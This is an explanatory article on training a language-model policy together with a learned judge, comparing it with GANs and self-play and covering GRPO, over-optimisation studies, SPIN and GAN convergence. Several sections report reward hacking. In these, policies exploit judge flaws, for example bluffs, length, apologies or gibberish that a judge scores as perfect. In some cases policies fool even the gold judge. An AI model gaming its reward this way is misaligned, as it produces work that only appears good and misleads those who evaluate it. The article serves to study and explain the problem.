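# Training a language model and its judge against each other: the analogy with generative adversarial networks

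## Why would anyone train the judge along with the policy?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to prompts, each answer receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model in this role the policy and the score its reward.

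A short program can supply the reward for a school arithmetic problem. No such program exists for medical advice or short stories, so developers have a second model, the judge, score the policy's answers. The judge makes mistakes, and a policy that trains on its scores for long enough learns to trigger them, which is known as reward hacking. One proposed remedy is co-training, in which the judge keeps learning during the run so that it can mark down whatever the policy has begun to exploit. Co-training resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique from 2014 in which one network generates samples while another learns to tell them from real ones. It also resembles self-play, in which a board-game program improves by playing against copies of itself.

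### Sampling, scoring, updating

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), now a common algorithm for this kind of training. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the group's average score is the baseline, so an answer counts as good only if it beats the others in its group. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a separate network to estimate the baseline. GRPO turns each score into an "advantage":

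advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge scores four answers 7, 7, 5 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 9. The mean is 5, the deviations from it are 2, 2, 0 and −4, and the standard deviation is √6, or about 2.45. Dividing the deviations by the standard deviation gives advantages of 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first two answers, lowers it for those in the fourth, and does not push those in the third either way. (GRPO also limits how far any token's probability can move in one update.) Scores of 9, 9, 7 and 3 would produce the same advantages, because only relative scores matter. If all four answers score the same, the standard deviation is zero and, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, the gradient vanishes.

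Now suppose the judge overrates confident prose and gives the fourth answer, a bluff, 9 instead of the 1 it deserves. The mean rises to 7 and the advantages become 0, 0, −1.41 and 1.41, so training reinforces the bluff but neither of the two sound answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that under GRPO such an error takes hold only if the policy samples the flawed answer and the judge accepts it, and that this happens on hard prompts, where the exploit is often the only answer in its group to receive any reward.

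Many runs add a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, in this case the policy's from that of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. In the usual objective for training on human feedback, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out in their survey, the policy maximises

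average score − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where λ sets the price of moving. For a single answer the cost is λ times the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, so an answer that the policy now writes ten times as often as the starting model did costs about 2.3λ. The penalty rests on the hope that the judge is reliable for text like the starting model's, which makes long excursions for a slightly higher score a bad bargain.

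### Checkers and learned judges

A checker is a program or rule that decides whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running a test suite on submitted code. Training on these verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Checkers also have flaws. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that looks only at the final result gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a real derivation. But a model can't make a wrong number correct by polishing the answer around it.

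A learned judge has no such fixed point. One common kind is the reward model, a network that scores an answer with a single number. Developers fit it to pairs of answers in which a person, or a stronger model, has marked the better one. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into a probability of preference, 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), so a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to grade answers, often with a rubric, a list of criteria written for that particular prompt.

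Much of what people want from a language model has only a learned judge to score it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give the examples of medical advice and explaining a research area. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation, and notes that without a ground truth every reward function is a proxy.

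### How a frozen judge fails

Developers usually train the judge first and then freeze it. But as the policy improves, its answers move away from the distribution the judge learned from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats this as a case of covariate shift, in which a model receives inputs unlike those it was fitted to. Lengths, formats and tricks that were rare in the judge's data become common in the policy's output, and the judge has to extrapolate to score them.

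Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge will learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep adding words long after they stop helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A judge can have such a quirk and still agree with human raters on nearly all ordinary answers. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the outcome of training depends on the judge's accuracy among the best answers, and average accuracy can hide a weakness there.

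Gao and colleagues also made the classic measurement of the effect, known as over-optimisation. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then trained a policy against a frozen proxy, while the gold model scored the policy's answers without influencing the training.

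The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL between the policy and its starting point, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

with α standing for the gain and β for the part that over-optimisation eats away. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a modest fall in β lets the policy travel a good deal farther before more training starts to hurt. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More comparisons helped as well, although below about 2,000 of them the proxies did little better than chance. The KL penalty was a disappointment: the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive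 to their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. Random error in the judge would not be enough to cause it. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, training a policy to raise the proxy score would partly fit the noise, but the gold score would still rise, only more slowly. The distinction affects the remedy, since it is much easier to give a judge new training data than to make it free of noise. The experiment's gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment did not measure any gap between the labels and what people really want.

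Those models were of the GPT-3 generation, but newer models show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical rubrics. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini was the judge, and every 20 steps Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to a separate set of health questions. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell more steeply, dropping 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Claude's grades are not ground truth either, but as Yang and colleagues argue, a constant bias would shift its whole curve and could not make it fall while GPT-4o mini's rose.

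A larger frozen judge delays reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three policies against judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. When the judge scored without reasoning first, every policy ended in severe reward hacking. Larger judges delayed it and allowed a higher peak in the gold score, and a KL penalty failed to prevent it. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies with high gold scores, but inspection showed that these policies had learned to fool the gold judge too.

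More data for the frozen judge helps only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the paper's theory, the KL that a policy can safely reach grows as the logarithm itself. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain that a thousand comparisons allow would take a trillion. The experiments selected or reweighted high-scoring samples instead of training a policy, so the numbers may not carry over directly. The theory also assumes that the pairs for comparison are fixed before anyone knows which answers will matter, so it does not cover a judge that keeps learning from the policy's own output.

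### The generative adversarial network

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) addresses a different problem, how to make a network produce samples that resemble a given data set. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator, which acts as the judge, estimates the probability that each real or generated sample it receives is real. Both train at the same time, so the judge is not frozen. The discriminator is trained to tell real samples from generated ones, and the generator is trained to make the discriminator err.

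To carry this over to language models, let the policy be the generator and let reference answers, written by human experts or a stronger model, be the real samples. The discriminator's output then becomes the policy's reward. With y for an answer and D(y) for the discriminator's probability that y is a reference answer, the minimax objective is

min over the policy, max over D, of: E_ref[log D(y)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(y))]

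where E_ref averages over reference answers and E_policy over the policy's answers. The discriminator raises the total by giving reference answers values near 1 and the policy's answers values near 0. The policy can affect only the term on the right, and lowers it by writing answers that the discriminator takes for references. One side's gain is the other's loss.

Hold the policy still for a moment and let the discriminator become as good as it can. For any particular answer, its payoff is p_ref(y) log D(y) + p_policy(y) log(1 − D(y)), where p_ref(y) and p_policy(y) are the probabilities of that answer under the two sources. Setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

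D(y) = p_ref(y) / (p_ref(y) + p_policy(y))

Training the judge along with the policy appeals to people worried about reward hacking because an up-to-date discriminator lowers the score of a trick as the policy overuses it. A frozen judge would give the trick the same score on its ten-thousandth appearance as on its first. Suppose experts give a certain answer once in a thousand times. While the policy gives it once in ten thousand times, the discriminator scores it 0.91. If that high score leads the policy to give the answer nine times in a thousand, the score drops to 0.1.

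Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if both players can be arbitrary functions, the game has a unique solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution and D equals ½ everywhere. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains that to reach this solution, each player must be able to change its function directly. Real networks change only through their weights, and GANs are known to oscillate in practice.

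### Retraining the judge

The simplest proposal is to alternate between training the policy and training the judge on the policy's latest outputs, instead of keeping the judge frozen. The judge's training data then change as the policy changes, and they include a new trick soon after it appears.

Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the effect of this. Suppose the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh human labels and a new reward model before each. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score is β · d · log k higher than with a single round. The gain comes entirely from a smaller over-optimisation term. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

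Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment on small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy judges had 70 and 160 million. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the latest policy's answers. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but for most variants the gains tailed off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four in every variant they tried. The judge did much better when it trained on the answers from all rounds than when it trained on only the newest.

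Fresh labels are the main expense in keeping the judge up to date. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment the gold model supplied them, but in a real run people would have to grade new answers every time the policy changed. A GAN instead labels each answer by its source, so nobody has to grade it. Reference answers are positive examples, and the policy's latest answers are negative ones. Wang and colleagues are wary of letting the two models adapt to each other at all, because they say this often stabilises the judge's blind spots instead of removing them.

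## Is a learning judge the same thing as an improving opponent?

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever why there were no public proposals for self-play that worked with language models. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, answered that self-play "did find a home, but just in a different form". His examples were debate, where two models argue before a judge; prover-verifier set-ups, where one model checks another's solutions; and a language-model judge that is "also incentivized to find mistakes in your work". He granted that this is "not exactly self-play" and called it a related adversarial set-up. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate, had also likened it to self-play, according to Quanta Magazine.

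Sutskever was interested in self-play because it offered a way to make models using only computing power, without data. He found its old form, in which agents compete directly, too narrow and useful mainly for skills like negotiation and strategy. Training a model against a judge removes that limit, because a judge can score any kind of text. Whether this method also avoids the need for data depends on what the judge learns from.

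A month earlier Patel had asked Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, whether better judges would take "some sort of GAN-like approach". Karpathy was sceptical. He described a run in which the judge suddenly began giving perfect scores to maths solutions that started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had never seen such text in training. Developers can add the string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but Karpathy expected the retrained judge to still have "an infinity of adversarial examples". He thought they would probably get harder to find with each round, though he wasn't sure. If they do, co-training might still work, because a trick that the policy never finds during the run does no harm.

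### AlphaZero's game

AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, with the same network on both sides. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, and training does not change them. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so the game is zero-sum, meaning the two players' results always add up to zero. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo had first learned from databases of recorded games. AlphaZero relied on self-play and became stronger than its rivals in all three games, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). In chess, it did so despite searching only 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish, according to the original paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

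AlphaZero plays both sides with the same network, so the opponent improves exactly as fast as the player. Its average result against itself therefore stays level throughout training and doesn't measure how well it plays. Individual games still have winners, and the network learns from them.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for his poker programs, thinks the parallel between AlphaGo and language models fails at self-play, as he explained in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025). AlphaGo trained on human games, then gained a lot from searching ahead during play, and self-play finally took such programs far beyond human ability. Language models have gone through pre-training on human text and now reason at length before they answer, so people want to add self-play as the last step. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play converges to a minimax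 equilibrium, a way of playing that on average loses to nobody. That is clearly the goal in chess and Go, but less clearly in poker, where the minimax strategy wins less from weak opponents than a strategy that exploits their mistakes. Outside two-player zero-sum games, Brown expects self-play to produce "really weird behavior", for example in maths. Amplify Partners' *Self-play and autocurricula in the age of agents*, an investor's blog post, quotes his example of a teacher model that will set impossible problems because it is rewarded whenever the student model fails.

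*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* describes most language tasks as partially or fully cooperative. Self-play's guarantee covers competitive games, so the paper treats it as an open question whether self-play can improve language models.

Self-play can also work in games that aren't zero-sum. Eugene Vinitsky, a professor at New York University, worked with a team at Apple on a simulated driver that learned among copies of itself, without any data from human drivers. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving* (2025), he pointed out that being good at a two-player zero-sum game is well defined, whereas nobody can write down what good driving is in the abstract. The team approximated it with a large reward for reaching a destination, penalties for collisions and small rewards for such things as staying in lane. They also had to add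 traffic law by hand, because cars that train only among themselves will never discover what a stop sign means. Vinitsky cautioned that a simulation is a limited test of human-level driving. Like AlphaZero, the cars had no way to change how they were scored, whereas a learned judge does the scoring and changes with every update.

### What a judge earns its reward for

There is no rulebook for judging whether a short story is good, so the judge has to learn its standard from its own training. Developers have rewarded judges for distinguishing reference answers from the policy's answers, for matching correctness labels, for finding errors that a separate check confirms, and for making judgments that are consistent with each other.

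A judge that learns to tell the policy's answers from reference answers has the same task as the discriminator in a GAN. RARO, from *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), and RAL, from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), apply this setup to reasoning with no other source of reward. In its textbook form, the game is zero-sum. A stronger judge detects subtler differences between the policy's answers and the references, so the policy gets a more exact signal about where it deviates. But the signal doesn't distinguish differences that matter from those that don't. If the experts all write "colour" and the policy writes "color", the judge can identify the policy's answer by its spelling as reliably as by a wrong diagnosis.

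The game is different when the judge is trained on correctness labels. A checker labels each answer right or wrong, and the judge, which scores the answer without seeing the label, earns more the closer its score is to the label. When the policy writes a right answer and the judge gives it full marks, both get the highest possible reward, so the game isn't zero-sum. Their rewards conflict only where the judge errs, because giving a wrong answer full marks raises the policy's reward and lowers the judge's. A stronger judge makes fewer such errors. At best it reproduces the checker's labels, which helps on prompts where no checker is available. When one model does both jobs, learning to judge can also improve its answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained a model only to judge its own solutions, with labels from a rule-based checker, and found that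 it also became better at producing them.

Sutskever's phrase about finding mistakes fits *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) best. In this system, a policy solves maths problems and a second language model, the judge, assesses each logically complete slice of the reasoning. The policy earns reward for sound steps that lead to the correct final answer, and the judge earns reward for detecting errors correctly. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the paper reports gains of 7.3 and 10.0 points for two small models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model.

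Whether an error-finding game is zero-sum depends on how it assigns rewards. If the judge earns a point for every confirmed error and the policy loses one, the game is zero-sum, and the judge can earn nothing more once the policy stops making errors. If the judge also earns a point for passing a sound step, a perfect judge and a perfect policy can both get full reward. In both versions, a stronger judge shows the policy where a real fault lies, which a discriminator isn't guaranteed to do. But something has to confirm the fault, or the judge can earn points for invented errors, much as Brown's teacher model earns them for impossible problems.

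Some training methods reward a judge for agreeing with itself. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), for instance, treats the majority vote among a model's own solutions as the correct answer. This makes the game cooperative, because the policy and the judge both succeed whenever the solutions agree. A more consistent judge gives the policy no new information about whether those solutions are correct.

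### A reward that the policy cannot influence

It is odd that a network that learns to evaluate should be the opponent of the network it evaluates, since in reinforcement learning the two usually cooperate. Actor-critic methods train an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which learns to predict how much reward those actions will bring. Similarly, AlphaZero's network both proposes moves and estimates who will win from a given position, and training fits these estimates to the results of finished games. Better estimates make AlphaZero play better, so its learning judge helps the player instead of opposing it.

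*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) shows how the conflict arises by rewriting the GAN as an actor-critic problem. In a language-model version of this construction, a fair coin decides whether the judge receives a reference answer or one written by the policy. The reward is 1 for a reference answer and 0 for the policy's, and the judge learns to predict this reward from the text. The policy never sees the coin and can't affect it, so the expected reward is ½ whatever the policy writes. The true policy gradient, the direction in which changing the writing would increase the expected reward, is therefore always zero.

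The judge cannot learn this from examples alone. It learns to value features that correlate with a reward of 1. If references tend to cite a dosage, for instance, the judge values dosages and the policy starts to include them. This doesn't change how the coin lands. Dosages now appear in both the references and the policy's outputs, so they no longer predict the reward. The judge corrects its prediction by lowering their value, which takes away what the policy had gained. Pfau and Vinyals trace the adversarial behaviour of GANs to this effect, whereas an actor and critic normally have complementary objectives.

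A judge that predicts correctness is in the ordinary situation of predicting something the policy can change, namely whether the answer is right. A discriminator predicts only where the text came from.

Pfau and Vinyals note that a confident discriminator leaves the generator with almost no gradient, so developers usually have the generator maximise log D(y) instead of minimising log(1 − D(y)). The two networks' payoffs then no longer cancel exactly, although their goals are still opposed.

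### Where each game ends

Brown's warning about leaving two-player zero-sum games doesn't quite apply to the GAN, which is itself such a game and has a minimax solution. But the solution to chess is perfect play, which no human game record contains, while the solution to the GAN is the reference distribution.

Take a prompt with three possible answers. The references are A 70% of the time, B 30% and C never. The policy currently writes A with probability 0.3, B with 0.6 and C with 0.1. The optimal discriminator divides the reference probability by the sum of the two:

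D(A) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.7

D(B) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.33

D(C) = 0 / (0 + 0.1) = 0

Training on these scores moves the policy towards A and away from B, which is an improvement if the experts are right to prefer A. It also removes C, even if C is a shorter proof that none of the experts thought of. The discriminator gives C a score of 0 because no reference looks like it, and it would give gibberish the same score.

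If the discriminator were now frozen, the policy would do best by always writing A. But retraining the discriminator against a policy that writes only A lowers D(A) to 0.7/1.7, or 0.41, and raises D(B) to 1, so the rewards push the policy back towards B. This stops only when the policy writes A 70% of the time and B 30%. Both answers then score 0.5, which leaves no reward differences within a GRPO group, and learning ends. If B is a mistake that experts make 30% of the time, the finished policy makes it just as often.

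A score of one half marks the end of the game between a policy and a discriminator, whereas AlphaZero averages the equivalent of one half throughout training and keeps improving. A move that no human has ever played earns AlphaZero a full point if it wins, because the rules don't refer to human play. On Latent Space, Brown calls the moves of today's Go programs incomprehensible to humans. A policy trained against a discriminator can't learn anything comparable, at least in the ideal case, because it loses reward for differing from the references.

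Training against the other judges also has an end point. With correctness labels, training stops when the policy is right as often as the checker can verify. With confirmed errors, it stops when no confirmable errors remain. Both end points can be well beyond the experts' ability. With a judge that rewards agreement, training stops once all the answers match, whether or not they are true.

The example is harsher than real training in one respect, because it assumes a discriminator with access to the exact probability of every answer. A real discriminator is trained on perhaps a single reference per prompt and has to generalise. If correctness most often distinguishes references from policy answers, the network may learn to recognise correctness and give C a decent score. But its training data will also include C as a negative example, and the better it fits those data, the closer it comes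 to the ideal discriminator, which scores C at 0.

### Is imitation really a low ceiling?

The usual defence is that references are specific to their prompts. A policy can memorise the reference answers to its training problems, but it has to solve new problems to match their correct answers. If every expert gives the same right number on a maths question, a policy that matches the experts is right every time and cannot do better. The ceiling becomes noticeable where the references contain mistakes or a better answer exists.

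This ceiling also applies only to the part of the output that the judge compares. RAL's references include no worked reasoning, according to *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, so the policy can reach a reference-like answer by a route that no expert took. The choice of references also matters. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes GAD, which uses the GAN structure to transfer abilities from a proprietary teacher model to another model. The teacher's level may be far above that of the model being taught. The ceiling is therefore less of a problem for a developer who wants to catch up with experts or a stronger model than for the developer of the strongest model, who can copy only people.

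### SPIN, a self-play method with a fixed target

In early 2024, Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced SPIN, a self-play method with a formula based on the imitation game, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). They named AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, among their inspirations. SPIN starts with a model that has already trained on a set of reference answers. In each round, the current model answers the same prompts, and a new copy of it trains to prefer the reference answers to the current model's answers. The new copy then answers the prompts in the next round.

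SPIN needs no separate judge, because the model's own probabilities supply the score:

score(y) = λ · log(p_new(y) / p_old(y))

An answer scores high if the new model assigns it a higher probability than the old model did. Training widens the gap between the scores of the reference answer and the old model's answer, and λ controls how far the model moves in a round. The new model acts as the discriminator during training and as the generator afterwards.

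Chen and colleagues derived what a round does if training finds the exact optimum. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

p_old(y) · (p_ref(y) / p_old(y))^(1/λ)

With λ = 2 this is the square root of the product of p_old and p_ref. For the policy above, which wrote A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, one round gives 0.52, 0.48 and 0, and a second gives 0.61, 0.39 and 0, approaching the experts' 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Chen and colleagues also proved that a policy equal to the reference distribution is optimal for every λ, so training stops there, and that any other policy can still be improved for some λ.

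The experiments are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues started with a version of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, already trained on about 200,000 dialogues, and drew 50,000 prompts from the same data. OpenAI's models had generated these dialogues, although Chen and colleagues call the target answers human. Over four rounds, the trained model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about one. Continuing to train on the reference answers alone gained no more than 1%, so the model learned something from comparing them with its own answers that it had not learned by imitating the same data.

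In one example from the SPIN paper, the starting model was asked how commuters in Southampton travel, and it invented precise percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. The reference answer gave a general description and a caveat that current data weren't available. After a round of SPIN, the model did the same. It had learned the reference answer's caution, which is useful, but no new fact about Southampton.

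*NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for training language models, adopted SPIN within months. It describes the method as always treating the human response as "chosen" and the generated one as "rejected". This holds even when the model wrote the better answer. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Vinitsky for Interconnects, brought up SPIN as a method that isn't really set up as a game. Vinitsky said he didn't know this work well, but thought language-model self-play was "something quite different" from what his field means by the term, and closer to refining the distribution of a model's actions. That description fits SPIN, given the formula above.

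### Replacing the references

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed target made by humans "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model, and they suggested changing the target during training to get past it. The most obvious candidate for the new target is the policy's own best output. If someone or something selects the good answers from each batch, these can become the new references, and the target improves along with the policy.

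Go back to the policy that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and suppose a checker accepts A and C but rejects B. It accepts 40% of the answers, and among these A makes up 75% and C 25%. With the accepted answers as the new references, the optimal discriminator gives

D(A) = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.3) = 0.71

D(C) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.1) = 0.71

and gives B a 0. So C is no longer punished, and the ceiling that the experts imposed has gone.

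But the two accepted answers received the same score, as they always do with an optimal discriminator. If the checker accepts a share s of the policy's answers, this discriminator gives every accepted answer 1/(1 + s) and every rejected answer 0. GRPO uses only relative scores, so these produce the same advantages as the checker's own verdicts of 1 and 0. The optimal discriminator therefore adds nothing to the checker that selected its references. It can help only where the checker doesn't apply, such as on prompts without a known solution or on the individual steps of a solution.

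Later work has used it in this way. AIRL-S, a 2025 method described in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, co-trains a judge of individual reasoning steps on solutions that passed a correctness filter, and combines its scores with a reward for the right outcome. *Right in the Right Way* keeps human demonstrations as the references and multiplies the discriminator's score by a checker's verdict. A wrong answer then scores zero even if it looks expert, but a correct answer that looks nothing like the demonstrations still scores low, so C would do no better than before.

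In all of these methods, the target can improve only as far as the selection of references is reliable. A checker that selects the references serves the same purpose as the rules in chess, because it can identify a good answer that nobody has given before. If the judge's own scores select the references, its mistakes enter the next round's references, and the judge then trains to reproduce them.

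## Why do GANs oscillate, and what made them settle?

In theory, GAN training ends with a generator that reproduces the data and a discriminator that cannot distinguish its output from real data. In practice, training often fails to reach this point. The generator's output may keep changing from one kind of sample to another, or improve for more than a hundred thousand updates and then deteriorate sharply. Researchers have traced these failures to several causes, and each remedy addresses only some of them.

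### A GAN with two numbers

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied about the smallest GAN possible, which they call the Dirac-GAN. Every real sample is the number 0. The generator always outputs one number, θ, which training can change. The discriminator has a single weight, ψ, and gives a sample x the score ψx, where a higher score means "more likely fake". In its simplest version the payoff is the score of the generated sample:

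payoff = θψ

The discriminator is trained to raise the objective and the generator to lower it. At the only equilibrium, both numbers are 0, so the generator outputs the real value and the discriminator gives every input the same score.

Gradient training moves each player a small step h in the direction that helps it, as if the other player were standing still. The derivative of θψ with respect to θ is ψ, and with respect to ψ it is θ, so the simultaneous updates are

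θ_new = θ − hψ

ψ_new = ψ + hθ

If θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0, with h = 0.1, the generated sample is to the right of the real one, so ψ grows and pushes θ to the left. After 16 steps θ is almost 0, where it should stay, but ψ has climbed to 1.08, so the next update pushes θ past the target. ψ starts to fall only once θ is negative, and by the time ψ is back at 0, θ has reached about −1.17. Then the same thing happens in the other direction.

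The circle also widens. Squaring the two updates and adding them gives

θ_new² + ψ_new² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²)

so each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1 that is half a percent per step, and after 100 steps the distance has grown from 1 to 1.64. Smaller steps slow the drift but can't reverse it: Mescheder and colleagues proved that even with infinitely small steps the distance stays constant. When the players took turns instead of moving simultaneously, the pair went round in stable cycles.

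The trouble is that nothing rewards the discriminator for calming down. When θ is 0 the payoff is 0 whatever ψ is, so a steep discriminator does as well as a flat one. A gradient penalty supplies the missing incentive by charging the discriminator γψ²/2, where ψ is the slope of its score and γ the strength of the penalty. Its update becomes

ψ_new = ψ + h(θ − γψ)

With γ = 1 and the same start, the distance after 100 steps is about 0.01. With γ = 2 the circling disappears and the distance falls to about 0.0004. But with γ = 10 the distance is still 0.37 after 100 steps, because a penalty this strong keeps the discriminator nearly flat, so it hardly moves the generator.

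Mescheder and colleagues argue that large GANs can behave like this when the real data fill only a thin slice of the space of possible samples, as photographs probably do in the space of all pixel grids. The discriminator's output can then slope steeply in directions that lead off the slice, without increasing the discriminator's loss. Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved that when the data fill the whole space, training converges if it starts near the equilibrium.

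### When the discriminator wins outright

Thin data also allow the discriminator to become perfect, which hinders the generator. An image generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's score, meaning how the score would change if each pixel changed a little. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that when real and generated samples lie on thin sets that don't line up exactly, some discriminator separates them without error and is flat around almost every sample. The slope there is zero, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve.

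They tested this by training an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then freezing the generator and training a new discriminator against it from scratch. Even after 25 passes, when the samples looked very good, the new discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero, and in some runs its accuracy reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates. After 4,000 updates, the gradient it passed to the generator had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude. Developers therefore need a discriminator that is strong enough to give accurate gradients but not so strong that the gradients nearly vanish.

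The usual workaround of maximising log D can make the generator's gradients unstable. The gradient of log D is the slope of D divided by D, so when both are close to zero, small errors in either can dominate the result. In the same experiment, these gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and following them made the samples worse.

This happens because, with an optimal discriminator, minimising the original loss amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. In the Dirac-GAN this divergence is log 2 for any nonzero θ, whether 10 or 0.1, and 0 only when θ is exactly 0. Moving the generator closer to the target therefore doesn't reduce the loss unless it reaches the target exactly.

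### What the discriminator forgets

The Dirac-GAN's discriminator is a straight line, so it can't mark samples on both sides of 0 as fake. A larger network could give 0 the lowest score and everything else a higher one, which would guide the generator to 0 from either side. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, explain why larger networks often fail to learn this. The discriminator trains only on the generator's current output, so each update can overwrite what it learned about earlier output, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

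In one experiment, the real data were eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. The generated points bunched together and travelled round the circle indefinitely. Points that the generator produced at update 3,000 counted as fake at the time, but by update 3,500 the discriminator classified them as real, so the generator could fool it by going back to them.

Thanh-Tung and Tran then gave the Dirac-GAN a small neural network as its discriminator. They proved that if the only fake sample the network trains on is the current one, its best response is a score that either always rises or always falls, as a straight line does. Trained this way, the generator and discriminator kept oscillating. When they added a single old fake sample to the training data, the discriminator learned to single out 0, and the generator settled there apart from small fluctuations.

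*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) independently reached the same diagnosis. Its remedy comes from research on networks that learn several tasks in sequence, where a penalty protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Thanh-Tung and Tran doubt that storing old samples is efficient for images, because the number needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension. They suggest more efficient kinds of memory, such as momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.

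They also tried giving real samples more weight in the discriminator's loss, so that it would keep recognising those far from the current fakes. They measured the effect with the Inception Score, an automatic rating of how recognisable and varied generated images are. On a set of small photographs, weighting real samples ten times as heavily raised the average score from 2.05 to 3.38 and cut the standard deviation across ten runs from 0.91 to 0.08.

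### Games without an equilibrium

The Dirac-GAN has an equilibrium, even though training can fail to reach it. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) showed in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that some GANs have none. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. One always exists if the generator can reproduce the data exactly. Farnia and Ozdaglar studied generators that can't, which is the normal case in practice because developers restrict the generator to keep training stable.

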